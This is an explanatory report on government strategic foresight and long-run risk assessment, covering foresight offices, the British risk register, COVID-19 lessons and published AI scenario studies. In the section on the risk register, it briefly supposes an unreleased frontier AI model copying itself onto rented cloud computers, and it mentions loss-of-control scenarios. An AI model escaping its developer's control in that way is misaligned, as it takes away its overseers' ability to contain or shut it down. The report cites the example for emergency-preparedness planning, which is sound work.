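# Government strategic foresight on emerging technologies, and why few governments do it for AI

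## What is strategic foresight, and what do government foresight offices do?

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve decisions made now. Governments use it for questions about conditions ten to thirty years from now, such as how an ageing country will pay for care or how a warmer climate will affect its farms and ports. Some have permanent foresight offices, usually close to the head of government or the chief scientist. Few governments have published studies of how far artificial intelligence (AI) itself could advance and what would follow, although it seems a natural subject for these offices. The exact number depends on what counts as such a study, and any secret work would not appear in the public record.

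The terminology varies from country to country. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* uses "foresight" for the use of particular methods and "futures" for the wider activity. *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook for public servants from Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, uses the two words interchangeably. Neither guide uses either word to mean prediction.

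### One question, treated three ways

Suppose a health ministry must decide how many radiologists to train. A student who enters medical school this year will not read scans unsupervised for about a decade, and software that reads scans keeps improving.

A forecaster would answer with a forecast, a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, which people can later score as right or wrong. For example, the forecaster might give an 80% probability that hospitals will need between 1,500 and 2,100 radiologists in 2040.

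A risk assessor would start from the existing training plan and ask which events could disrupt it, such as a cyberattack that disables the scan-reading software in every hospital at once. The assessor would estimate how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do, propose a backup, and enter the threat in a risk register, the government's list of threats ranked by likelihood and impact.

A foresight team would ask what sort of world the new radiologists might work in. It would begin with horizon scanning, the regular search for early signs of change that could matter to policy: a hospital abroad that lets software clear normal scans, say, or a lawsuit over a missed tumour. From these signs the team picks out the critical uncertainties, meaning the factors that are both very important to the outcome and very hard to predict. One might be how much of the reading software takes over.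 Another might be whether patients and courts accept a diagnosis that no doctor has signed. Crossing the two gives four scenarios, each a coherent account of one possible future, usually with no probability attached. (The British guide shows a grid of just this kind, with Britain as a leader or follower in innovation on one axis and open or closed nations on the other.)

The team then stress-tests the plan by checking whether the planned number of training places would work in each scenario. If that number leaves a shortage of specialists in one scenario and hundreds of idle specialists in another, the ministry may do better to make sure it can move doctors between specialties within two years than to keep looking for the right number. This is capability-based planning, which means deciding what a government must be able to do across many scenarios instead of preparing for the most likely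 one.

The theory behind foresight goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know or can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. The Centre for Strategic Futures bases its case for foresight on this distinction. Prediction works well for next quarter's procurement, passenger flows or electricity demand, because cause and effect stay stable. Risk management works well for specific, well-understood events such as a hacked database. Foresight is for cases where past patterns no longer hold. Many writers now call the extreme case deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. An office can at least find out how much experts disagree by running a Delphi survey, in which they answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's.

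*Introduction to Foresight* (2018), a training text from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, makes a more practical argument. Most organisations watch developments that are likely and large, which are in the news anyway, and many handle them well. They tend to ignore developments of low or unknown probability that could still have a large impact, because analysts cannot see how these would affect them, or consider them a problem for later or for someone else.

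The Singaporean handbook goes further, arguing that the world has become less predictable, with more shocks, tighter connections and faster change. Its best example is the ship that ran aground in the Suez Canal in 2021 and held up nearly 12% of global trade. This shows how far the effects of a surprise can spread, but it is weaker evidence that surprises have become more common. Forecasting and foresight are also less distinct than the handbook's wording suggests. Forecasters do assign probabilities to unprecedented events, and a minister who hears that four futures are all plausible still has to decide how much money to put toward each.

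Debates about AI have their own terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so two experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may disagree only about what counts as AGI. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The term is unrelated to horizon scanning.

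### From war planning to the civil service

In the United States, foresight began mainly in the military after the Second World War, according to the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a set of country studies commissioned by the British government. RAND, a research organisation that linked military planning to research and development decisions, separated from the Douglas Aircraft Company in 1948 and developed scenarios and other techniques. The oil company Shell brought scenarios into business planning in the early 1970s, and later planners cite its team as the model.

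Governments took up foresight in different ways. Canada set up an interdepartmental committee on technological forecasting in 1973. The economic crisis of the early 1990s prompted Finnish ministries, companies and research bodies to adopt foresight methods, and led parliament to create a temporary Committee for the Future in 1993. Parliament later made the committee permanent. From 1997, the US National Intelligence Council published assessments of the next twenty years, timed for each incoming presidential administration.

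Singapore's foresight work grew most directly out of the military. Its Ministry of Defence began using futures methods in the late 1980s, as the prime minister recounts in the tenth-anniversary issue of the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight*. In 1995 the government opened a Scenario Planning Office inside the Public Service Division, which runs the civil service. It renamed this the Strategic Policy Office in 2003, to stress that scenarios should lead to strategy. In 2009 (2010 according to the School of International Futures), it founded the Centre for Strategic Futures, which had no day-to-day operational duties, to try out new methods, look for rare and damaging surprises, and draw up contingency plans. In 2015 the centre moved into the Strategy Group, which plans for the whole government from within the Prime Minister's Office.

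Other Singaporean agencies set up their own foresight units, sometimes after a shock. The food and veterinary authority created a scanning unit in 2010 in response to the discovery of melamine, an industrial chemical, in Chinese milk powder and pet food, where no regulator had expected it. By about 2017, more than a dozen agencies were doing futures work, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future*.

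### Four offices

The British, Singaporean, Canadian and Finnish offices all claim roughly the same purpose, to make officials think further ahead. They differ in where they are placed in government and who does the work.

Britain has a team for technology insights, futures and foresight in its Government Office for Science. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser leads the office, which works with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team aims to get every civil servant to consider future change routinely, so much of its output supports other people's work: a toolkit of methods, a collection of long-run trends, monthly introductory sessions, a three-week online course, and a contract framework through which departments can hire any of 35 outside suppliers. It also assesses new technologies and has published more than 30 long reports under the Foresight name in over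 20 years. The Cabinet Office has its own foresight staff in the Joint Data and Analysis Centre, and many departments run scanning teams, according to the Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*.

The Centre for Strategic Futures is much closer to power. It describes itself as a think tank inside government, with a mandate to do open-ended, long-range research and examine the government's blind spots. It helps prepare the National Scenarios, writes discussion papers, runs roundtables and a biennial conference, and trains more than a hundred officers a year in courses called FutureCraft. Its staff also run a process for "emerging strategic issues", in which they collect weak signals, discuss them with the agencies concerned, and research the most consequential in depth. The centre also draws on outsiders, including an international fellow and Peter Ho,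 a senior adviser who has long championed this work.

The centre's staff openly discuss a trade-off in its position within government. They want enough distance from current policy to challenge it, and they borrow a phrase about Shell's scenario team to say that they should be "tolerated but not embraced" by the rest of government. They also say that moving into the Strategy Group in 2015 made it easier to turn their findings into advice that policymakers could use. Working close to planners helps a unit learn what worries them, but the unit may come to share those worries.

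Policy Horizons Canada, by contrast, reports to the employment minister through the department's deputy minister, its top civil servant. According to Policy Horizons Canada's *About Us*, a steering committee of deputy ministers and other senior figures oversees the unit, with members from finance, justice, health and the signals-intelligence agency as well as some academics. A deputy secretary to the cabinet co-chairs the committee, which gives the unit a link to the centre of government that its place in the employment department does not. Its mandate includes "analyzing emerging policy landscapes", holding forward-looking conversations and building foresight literacy across the federal service (Policy Horizons Canada, 2024). It has a director general and at least two directors. The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, puts the unit's annual budget at 3.8 million Canadian dollars after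 a 6% rise. The unit publishes studies but doesn't comment on government decisions, and it lists AI as one of its four current areas of work, alongside the economy, society and governance.

Outside assessments of Canadian foresight conflict. The School of International Futures gave Canada top marks for both foresight activity and impact, and called its foresight structures among the most resilient. Sustainable Governance Indicators, an international comparison of how countries are run, found in 2024 that Canada has little strategic foresight and that electoral cycles guide many decisions. The School's account, written by people who work in foresight professionally, relies heavily on the existence of units, networks and training. Sustainable Governance Indicators looks at whether decisions take a long view, which they may not do even in a country with many foresight units.

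Finland has spread foresight work most widely. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates it, but officials from all twelve ministries do it as part of their ordinary duties. Once in each electoral term they produce the Government Report on the Future, which the government must submit to parliament. The system also includes a Government Foresight Group of experts, a national network of foresight producers, the parliamentary Committee for the Future, and Sitra, a public fund that parliament set up in 1967 and that answers directly to parliament.

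The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts government foresight offices by which of six functions they perform for a government. Of these four countries' main offices, it discusses only Finland's. The matches below for the other three are based on each office's description of its work.

| Function | Example from the OECD | Closest match among the four offices |
|---|---|---|
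| Independent advice and help with methods across policy areas | Finland's Government Foresight Group | Britain, Canada, Singapore |
| Setting or shaping the government's agenda | France Stratégie, which reports to the prime minister | None |
| A minister, commissioner or adviser for one long-term agenda | The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | None |
| Joint projects between ministries | RePLAN, a network of Portuguese planning units | Britain's Foresight projects; Finland |
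| Central analysis of large trends | PlanAPP, Portugal's planning centre | Singapore, Canada, Finland |
| A council or committee that advises politicians | Finland's Committee for the Future | None, though Finland's office writes for one |

All four can only advise, so a ministry can ignore a finding it dislikes, and the work has an effect only if someone with authority wants it. The OECD does not recommend any one arrangement. Its *A framework for rethinking institutional set-ups for anticipatory innovation* warns that governments often copy a foreign model without fitting it to their own circumstances. The OECD reports that, in Finland's experience, foresight works best inside existing structures, and a central unit with too much control becomes slow and loses touch with what ministries deal with.

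### A project from commission to parliament

Most foresight projects are small. For a study of the tools governments use to carry out policy, Policy Horizons Canada (2012) interviewed thirty experts and held workshops in April and May with more than twenty federal officials from twelve departments. Finland's latest Report on the Future is a far larger project, but it has the usual stages, and public documents cover it from mandate to parliamentary reply.

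A foresight project starts with a commission. The Government Office for Science's *Foresight projects* lists five criteria that help Britain's Chief Scientific Adviser choose new topics: a clear customer in government, a reason for the science office to lead, a long-term question, good timing, and a chance to inform a significant and identifiable policy outcome. These criteria guard against reports that nobody asked for, but they also count against any subject that no department is responsible for yet. Finland has less choice because its report is due every term and parliament has asked all ministries to prepare it together.

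The ministries then scanned for changes and, in November 2024, published an analysis of 26 drivers of change, from geopolitics to law. For each driver, officials asked what the change was, how it was appearing internationally, in the European Union and in Finland, and how it would affect Finland.

They drew fourteen critical uncertainties from the 26 drivers. Four were foreign powers or blocs (the European Union, the United States, China and Russia). The others were security, the global economy, the green transition, planetary boundaries, technological disruption, skills, wellbeing, values and attitudes, migration, and the state of democracy and the rule of law. Officials wrote several alternative paths to 2045 for each uncertainty. Even three paths for each would give 3^14, or 4,782,969, possible combinations, too many to examine one by one. The usual remedy is morphological analysis, which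 lists the possible values of several factors and removes contradictory combinations. The Finnish team set out all the paths in what it calls a futures table and asked which of them could occur together.

The table produced four scenarios for 2045: a world of cooperation, one of technology giants, one of blocs and one that is breaking apart. Written accounts describe how each scenario arises and what threats and opportunities it holds for Finland. Officials also added "wild cards", surprising events that a reader can add to any scenario to see what changes. Alongside the ministries' work, the government and Erätauko, a Finnish dialogue foundation, held forty discussions with about 300 people on their hopes and fears.

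The result, Valtioneuvosto's *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (2025), is part one of the Finnish government's report and runs to 163 pages. It came out in September 2025, though the ministries had planned to submit it that spring, according to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Preparation of Report on the Future continues*. It lists measures to prepare for each scenario and others worth taking whichever scenario comes about. The government's own conclusions fall under three headings: room for manoeuvre in the public finances, defence and internal security, and the level of education. None is about technology, even though technology giants dominate one of the four scenarios. A study this broad has to treat AI as one topic among many, and it has little room to cover how far the technology might go.

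Finland's government has to answer to parliament for its foresight work, whereas in many countries the last step is a slide presentation to senior officials. The Committee for the Future took expert evidence and issued its own report in early 2026, and the full parliament then adopted a position, Eduskunta's *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa* (2026). Parliament's first demand was that the government keep producing two reports a term but reverse their order, so that the broad scenario work is ready about a year before an election as a shared base of knowledge. A report published mid-term comes after the government has already written its programme. By February 2026 the ministries had already returned to the first step, updating the drivers of change, according to a presentation from Uudenmaan liitto (2026), the regional council for the Helsinki area.

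### AI as a tool for foresight

Foresight offices also use AI in their work, which is different from studying how AI might develop. For example, a team can use a chatbot to sort a thousand articles about farming without studying what chatbots will be able to do in 2035. The two are easy to confuse because publications on both tend to have "AI" and "foresight" in the title.

The main evidence on how foresight practitioners use AI is a mid-2025 survey by the OECD and the World Economic Forum of 167 practitioners in 55 countries. About two-thirds already used AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Of those users, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning. Most used it to gather and summarise material at the start of a project. A smaller group used it to propose ideas and criticise the team's own, and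 a very few had built it into the whole process, with automatic collection of documents and signals.

Respondents most often named saved time as a benefit (39%). One respondent estimated the gain at 10 to 15%, which is useful but doesn't fundamentally change how people work. The most common worry, at 30%, was that the output is unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Others complained that the tools rely too much on English-language, Western and historical material, which is a problem when people are using them to look for early signs of change in unfamiliar places.

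Among public-sector respondents, 53% said they had the relevant skills, compared with 93% in the private sector. The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful because some of the groups were small, with 167 respondents split across four sectors. The organisers also recruited through their own foresight networks and the Dubai Future Foundation's, so the sample leans towards people interested in the field.

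The respondents were also judging the models of mid-2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, and some of the complaints about shallow output may already be out of date. Better models would probably do little about the obstacles specific to government. Public-sector respondents pointed to rules on data security and confidentiality that keep sensitive internal documents out of AI tools. Only 27% of all users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for such work.

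## How do governments assess the long-run risks of a new technology?

Governments can assess the long-run risks of a new technology by ranking the harms it might cause or by exploring how people might come to use it. Emergency planners usually rank harms, because they have to decide what to prepare for with this year's budget, while foresight offices usually explore possible uses. Most governments do some of both, often in separate departments.

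### Ranking by likelihood and impact

Suppose a country's freight companies are switching to driverless lorries that all run the same software. Its emergency planners already worry about floods and power cuts, and must now decide how much to worry about a software fault that stops every lorry at once. The simplest method is to multiply the chance of each event by the damage it would do, which gives the expected damage. The figures below are invented, but the scores follow the British government's five-point scale for likelihood.

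| Risk | Chance in the next five years | Likelihood score | Damage if it happens | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major river flood | 20% | 4 | £2 billion | £400 million |
| National power cut | 0.5% | 2 | £60 billion | £300 million |
| Lorry software failure, low guess | 0.1% | 1 | £50 billion | £50 million |
| Lorry software failure, high guess | 3% | 3 | £50 billion | £1.5 billion |

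The flood ranks above the power cut, even though the power cut would do thirty times as much damage. That ranking is reasonable if the flood's 20% probability comes from a century of river levels, but nobody has records that long for driverless lorries. One engineer puts the chance of a software failure at 0.1% and another at 3%, and both can give reasons. The software failure is the country's smallest risk under the first estimate and its largest, by a wide margin, under the second.

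The planners may not need an exact probability for the software failure. Its expected loss exceeds the flood's if its probability is above 0.8%, since 0.8% of £50 billion is £400 million, so the engineers only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 0.8%. Sometimes they can, but under deep uncertainty they can't, and the £50 billion estimate is probably at least as uncertain as the probability.

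Real registers tend to be more elaborate. British officials plot each risk as a dot on a chart of likelihood against impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each likelihood band covers events about five times as probable as the band below. Departments score the impact on seven dimensions, including deaths, economic damage and harm to international relations, and combine the scores into one. They also rate their confidence in the result, and lines from each dot show the uncertainty. For the lorries, the line would stretch across three of the five likelihood bands, which reflects the uncertainty accurately but gives planners little new information.

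Officials estimate the likelihood of deliberate attacks differently, because past frequency is a poor guide to what an enemy will do next. They judge the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three judgements into one percentage. They plot the result on the same chart as flood risk, which makes the two estimates look equally well founded even though the attack estimate relies more on judgement.

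Critics of the British system have concentrated on this problem. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning warned in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that scoring likelihood and impact "may be misleading" and may create false confidence about priorities. The committee also found a bias against unlikely but very damaging events. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the committee, Hilton argued that Britain was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, because the national assessment captures them badly. New technologies produce many risks of that kind.

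### Exploring what could happen

The transport ministry in the same country could ask how driverless freight might change the country by 2045, without giving a percentage. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) covers twelve methods for this, grouped by whether they help a team see what is changing, work out what it could mean, or decide what to do. The team should settle the scope first, because a study of the future of the car, for example, would miss changes that a study of the future of mobility would include.

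Horizon scanning usually comes early in an assessment. The ministry's scanners would read research papers, patents, court judgments and foreign regulations, write a short note on each surprising item, and group the notes that seem related. One note might describe an insurer that refuses to cover driverless convoys, and another might describe thieves who have learned to stop a lorry by standing in front of it. Most of these early signs will turn out not to matter.

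Driver mapping reduces that collection to a manageable shortlist of forces, which scenario writers then build on. Participants sort the drivers of change under political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings, then place each on a grid by importance and uncertainty. The ageing of the country's lorry drivers matters a lot and is fairly predictable, so it belongs in every scenario. Public tolerance of deaths caused by software matters as much but is hard to predict, which makes it a critical uncertainty. The grid still relies on judgements of probability, though coarser ones, and these depend on who takes part.

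For a Delphi survey, the ministry might ask a panel of experts in what year half of long-distance freight will travel without a driver. Each expert gives a date and reasons, and the organisers circulate a summary without names between rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to contradict a famous professor. Britain's Food Standards Agency has used the method, according to a UK Government case study. The survey produces a range of opinion, along with the arguments for the extreme answers. It is hard to tell whether a range that narrows does so because the experts learned from each other or because they simply drifted towards the middle. If the range is still wide after three rounds, the ministry should not plan around a single date.

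Technology roadmapping sets out on a timeline what must happen to get from today's technology to a goal. For example, before driverless lorries can cross the country in winter, their sensors must work in snow, manufacturers must agree on how lorries signal to each other, and parliament must decide who pays after a crash. The roadmap shows which steps depend on which. Officials can also use it to monitor progress, and if a milestone arrives five years early, they have a reason to bring the legislation forward.

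In backcasting, the team chooses a future it wants and works backwards. Suppose ministers want a freight system in 2045 in which no single software fault can stop more than a tenth of the lorries. That requires at least ten independent software systems by then. For ten to survive commercially, competition rules would have to be in force by about 2035, and the government might have to stop buying all its lorries from one supplier now. The toolkit recommends backcasting as a cure for "present bias" in planning because it traces a chain of decisions back to the present. It does not show that the chosen future is achievable. It also requires ministers to agree on what they want, which may be the hardest part.

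Teams rarely use all twelve of the toolkit's methods. The quickest combination lets four to sixteen people test a policy against existing scenarios in a day, while the most thorough uses nine methods.

### Criminals and quantum technologies

In November 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published an account of an exploratory project on quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to compute, communicate and measure. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, and quantum sensors could detect things that ordinary instruments miss.

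The ministry hired SAMI Consulting, which had also helped to produce the toolkit, and the Government Office for Science shared the cost. The team studied how criminals might exploit quantum technologies over the next ten years or more, and what the government needs to do now (Penn, 2026, *Looking Ahead at Quantum*). It asked which technologies would be most useful to criminals, what crimes they could make possible or speed up, and which of the supposed dangers were hype. The team deliberately left out the question of when quantum technology will arrive.

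The main product was a library of 20 detailed scenarios on topics such as cybercrime, fraud, trafficking, surveillance and coercion. Some describe small changes, such as fraud with some help from a quantum computer. In one of the more disruptive types, criminals decrypt selected data stolen years earlier and use it for blackmail.

There were three other outputs. A timeline matches the maturity of each quantum capability with when criminals might start to use it. A framework links types of crime to families of technology and to the ways criminals could access that technology. A short paper for non-specialists corrects common misconceptions, such as the belief that a quantum computer is just a faster ordinary one.

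A useful finding from the timeline was that criminal risk does not closely follow the headline breakthroughs. Penn also reports that the transition, when old and new systems run side by side, may give criminals more opportunities than a fully quantum world would. Quantum sensing could undermine assumptions about privacy and concealment sooner than many people expect. Criminals are more likely to exploit insiders, experts and legitimate markets than to own advanced machines.

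These findings are plausible, and a ministry that had asked only when the first code-breaking computer would arrive would probably have missed most of them. But the account comes from the department that commissioned the work, and nobody can check most of the conclusions for years. Several are also claims about likelihood without numbers, such as the claim that insiders will probably matter more than stolen hardware, which ranks one risk above another. The framework is meant to help officials see which risks are credible, which are overstated and where government attention would do most good, so officials who act on the 20 scenarios will still have to rank the risks.

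### Does the British risk assessment leave out advanced AI?

The British government assesses the most serious risks to the country in its classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a public version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

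*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this system is badly suited to advanced AI. It says the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, and treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow and continuous one. If so, the government's main planning tool would miss the sudden, unfamiliar events that worry many AI researchers. Government documents support part of this account.

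An internal methodology paper from before 2022, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, required a "credible possibility" that a risk would occur within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. (One line of the paper gives the threshold as 0.00001%, or one in ten million, but the correct figure is 0.001%.) Attacks could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry them out and that Britain was vulnerable.

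The two-year limit no longer applies to accidents and natural hazards. Since the 2022 assessment, officials have assessed these risks over five years and malicious acts over two years. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps both periods, on the grounds that malicious threats change faster. An AI system that escaped its developer's control by accident would presumably be assessed over five years, and a terrorist's use of AI over two. The works that Mengesha and colleagues cite for the limits date from 2018 and 2021, before the change.

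Five years is still short for a technology whose effects may take decades to appear. British officials once looked much further ahead, with an early version of the assessment covering 20 years, according to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*. The government kept that long-range exercise separate from a five-year assessment of domestic emergencies until 2019, when it merged them. In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later asked ministers to go "well beyond two years". Lord Clement-Jones complained in a January 2023 debate that the government would not commit to looking beyond five years, and the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed that the main focus was on the next five (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

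It is less clear whether the 1 in 100,000 floor still applies. The floor does not appear in the 2023 method or the 2026 guide, though it may remain in classified guidance. The lowest band on the published scale covers anything below 0.2%.

Another rule in the older paper was probably a bigger obstacle for AI. Officials could set a risk aside for later review because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts now put severe AI risks well above 1 in 100,000. Such a risk could exceed that threshold and still stay off the list because no department could defend a specific estimate of its probability.

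The 2026 guide gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The main assessment has left out such risks since 2022, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now examines them separately. It covers 26 risks under seven themes, and one entry is on the use and capability of AI.

Whether a risk is labelled chronic or acute affects how the government prepares for it. The government generally responds to chronic risks by changing policy and strategy, and keeps emergency plans for acute, or sudden, risks. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased frontier AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone would have to detect this, decide which agency was in charge, and have the legal power to shut the computers down, perhaps within hours. A study of slow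 pressures on society is poorly suited to planning for such an emergency.

The government does give sudden AI failures some attention, however. Departments responsible for acute risks must now show how AI and other chronic risks could make those risks worse. According to the 2026 guide, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The technology department also keeps its own AI risk register. A Cabinet Office minister said in a written answer that this register includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). So "excluded" is too strong a word for the government as a whole, though it better fits the national list, which departments and local emergency planners use.

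### Influenza and COVID-19

The best-documented failure of the British system concerns pandemic influenza. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024), government assessments ranked it as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of COVID-19. It therefore topped the public register from the register's launch in 2008 until 2020.

In 2018, officials briefing the new health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. The 3% covers every influenza pandemic, including mild ones, while the 750,000 applies only to a very bad one, so it would be wrong to multiply them and expect 22,500 deaths a year. This mistake is easy to make with a risk register that shows one likelihood and one impact for each risk.

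Officials had a second scenario, for a new infectious disease other than influenza. They based it on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that countries managed to contain. In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario involved 820,000 deaths and illness in half the population, while the second involved 200 deaths and 2,000 cases of illness or injury. No scenario fell between the two, and none had a disease other than influenza becoming a pandemic.

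The rules for choosing scenarios help explain the gap. Officials wanted each scenario to represent a whole family of risks, and they could drop one whose effects resembled those of a more likely event. Under that rule, a coronavirus pandemic looks redundant because influenza already covers mass illness and death, even though the two diseases called for different preparations. The influenza scenario assumed widespread infection and left out countermeasures, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The SARS-like scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak while it was small. Nobody worked through a pandemic that testing, tracing and isolation might still slow.

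No one had assessed the possible effects of the countermeasures either. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, and that the risk assessments of the time still lacked a full analysis of such measures.

Mengesha and colleagues blame the failure on asymptomatic transmission (spread by people who feel well), which the influenza plans had not anticipated. The inquiry gave a broader diagnosis, finding five flaws: the assessment relied on one scenario and its likelihood, neglected prevention, neglected how one emergency sets off others, neglected long-term risks and vulnerable people, and was weakly linked to the plans. The inquiry also rejected the defence that nobody could have foreseen the pandemic. After SARS and a later coronavirus disease, MERS, another coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable, even at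 pandemic scale.

The inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and instead assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, including how to prevent them. It also recommended giving likelihood less weight, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had advised in 2021. The academy reasoned that officials cannot confidently estimate the likelihood of every risk, so decisions should depend more on impact and on how prepared the country is. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the inquiry that very unlikely events with huge impacts sometimes happen.

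This history is weaker evidence against ranking than it may seem. The inquiry accepted that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk, so officials may have had the order right and still failed because the disease that arrived was missing from their list. The government has added a missing scenario without giving up ranking. The 2026 register includes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, "disease X", with a 5–25% chance over five years.

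Defenders of ranking can also point out that a government has one budget. If it ignored likelihood and ranked by impact alone, it would first spend money on the worst event anyone could describe. In the invented table above, the flood would come last, although it has a higher expected cost than the power cut. The British assessment was meant from the start to "compare, assess and prioritise" risks. More scenarios also cost money to write and maintain. Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that it "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. She argued that it was not reasonable to plan for everything, and proposed instead identifying the capabilities the country needed and being able to adapt them quickly.

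Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, drew a lesson almost opposite to the inquiry's. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, he said ministers acted slowly in early 2020 because the government focused too much on whether the reasonable worst case would occur and too little on what was likely to happen. His point concerns decisions during an emergency, when new evidence arrives daily and probabilities become easier to estimate. It applies less to planning ten years ahead.

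The School of International Futures found that many foresight exercises had named pandemics as a key issue before COVID-19, but governments had failed to act on the warning or keep their attention on it.

In its reply to the inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario and said that departments must already consider several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building response capabilities that would help in many emergencies, such as stockpiles and expert teams. It also promised to pilot, by 2026, an assessment based on how prepared the country is for each risk instead of how likely the risk is.

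Assessing preparedness would suit new technologies better, because officials can find out whether anyone has the legal power to shut down a data centre without first agreeing on how likely they are to need it. This is the idea behind capability-based planning. However, a finance ministry still cannot afford to close every gap in preparedness, and a rough judgment of likelihood will probably influence which gaps it closes first.

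## Which governments have studied where AI could lead?

At least two national governments, Britain's and Canada's, have published work comparing several paths AI could take to 2030 or beyond, as has the OECD. Singapore, Finland, the EU institutions and ten other jurisdictions could well have similar studies, and the count below marks them "not checked" rather than "none found". The claim that few governments have done this work is therefore plausible but unproven.

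### The count

The count includes studies of AI that a government body made or co-hosted, that look to 2030 or later, and that compare several possible paths. It excludes think-tank work with no government partner, such as CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, even though that paper's scenarios cover similar topics.

Some studies examine what happens as schools, employers and families make more use of AI that is roughly as capable as today's, or somewhat better. Others examine how capable AI could become, including whether it could match or exceed people at most mental work. A government that has done only the first kind could be badly prepared. For example, a plan to retrain clerks who have lost their jobs assumes that there will still be other jobs that people do better than machines.

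Britain's Government Office for Science published the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* and an update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), sets out four paths that range from stalled to accelerated progress. In Canada, Policy Horizons Canada produced a set of scenarios, and a think tank ran a workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet.

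| Work | Date | Official role | Looks to | Paths | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Privy Council Office workshop | Held 26 March 2025, report 2026 | Co-host | 2030 | 5 | How capable AI could become |
| Canada: Policy Horizons scenarios | February 2026 | Author | About 2035 | 4 | Effects of adoption |
| UK: first scenarios | Made in 2023, published April 2025 | Author | 2030 | 5 | Both |
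| UK: updated scenarios | 15 June 2026 | Author | 2030 | 5 | Both |
| OECD: AI trajectories | 3 February 2026 | Author (intergovernmental) | 2030 | 4 | How capable AI could become |

(The April 2025 date comes from the foreword to the British update. One of its annex titles has April 2024 instead.)

The result depends a good deal on the criteria. Counting only studies written by governments would exclude the workshop, leaving Canada with only a study of adoption. If studies had to look beyond 2030, only the Policy Horizons scenarios would remain, and every study of how capable AI could become would be excluded.

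The 2030 cut-off also becomes less demanding every year. It was seven years away when British officials wrote their first set and is now just over three years away. Nothing in the table examines how capable AI could be by 2040, though foresight offices often look at least that far ahead.

Several other works come close to qualifying. Policy Horizons Canada's *The future of generative AI* (2023) looks only five years ahead. Finland's report on the future has scenarios for 2045 but treats AI as only one topic among many. In 2021, the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy published a large study of AI as a technology that affects the whole of society, as electricity did. That study would count if it compares several paths, but it is unclear whether it does.

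### Canada's twenty insights

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) came out in February of that year as the first product of a project across several departments. It contains the first ten in a series of short pieces called insights. Policy Horizons staff reviewed the literature, talked to analysts and decision-makers in government, and held long conversations with AI experts.

Each insight describes the present, then possible futures, then the implications. The first insight, for example, is about the internet. Advertising pays for most free online services today, and Google handles 91% of searches. AI agents might collect information for their users, so fewer people would see the advertisements. Websites would then need other income, such as subscriptions or the sale of user data. The implications include less work for web designers, more paywalls, and an internet that is hard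 to use without an AI tool.

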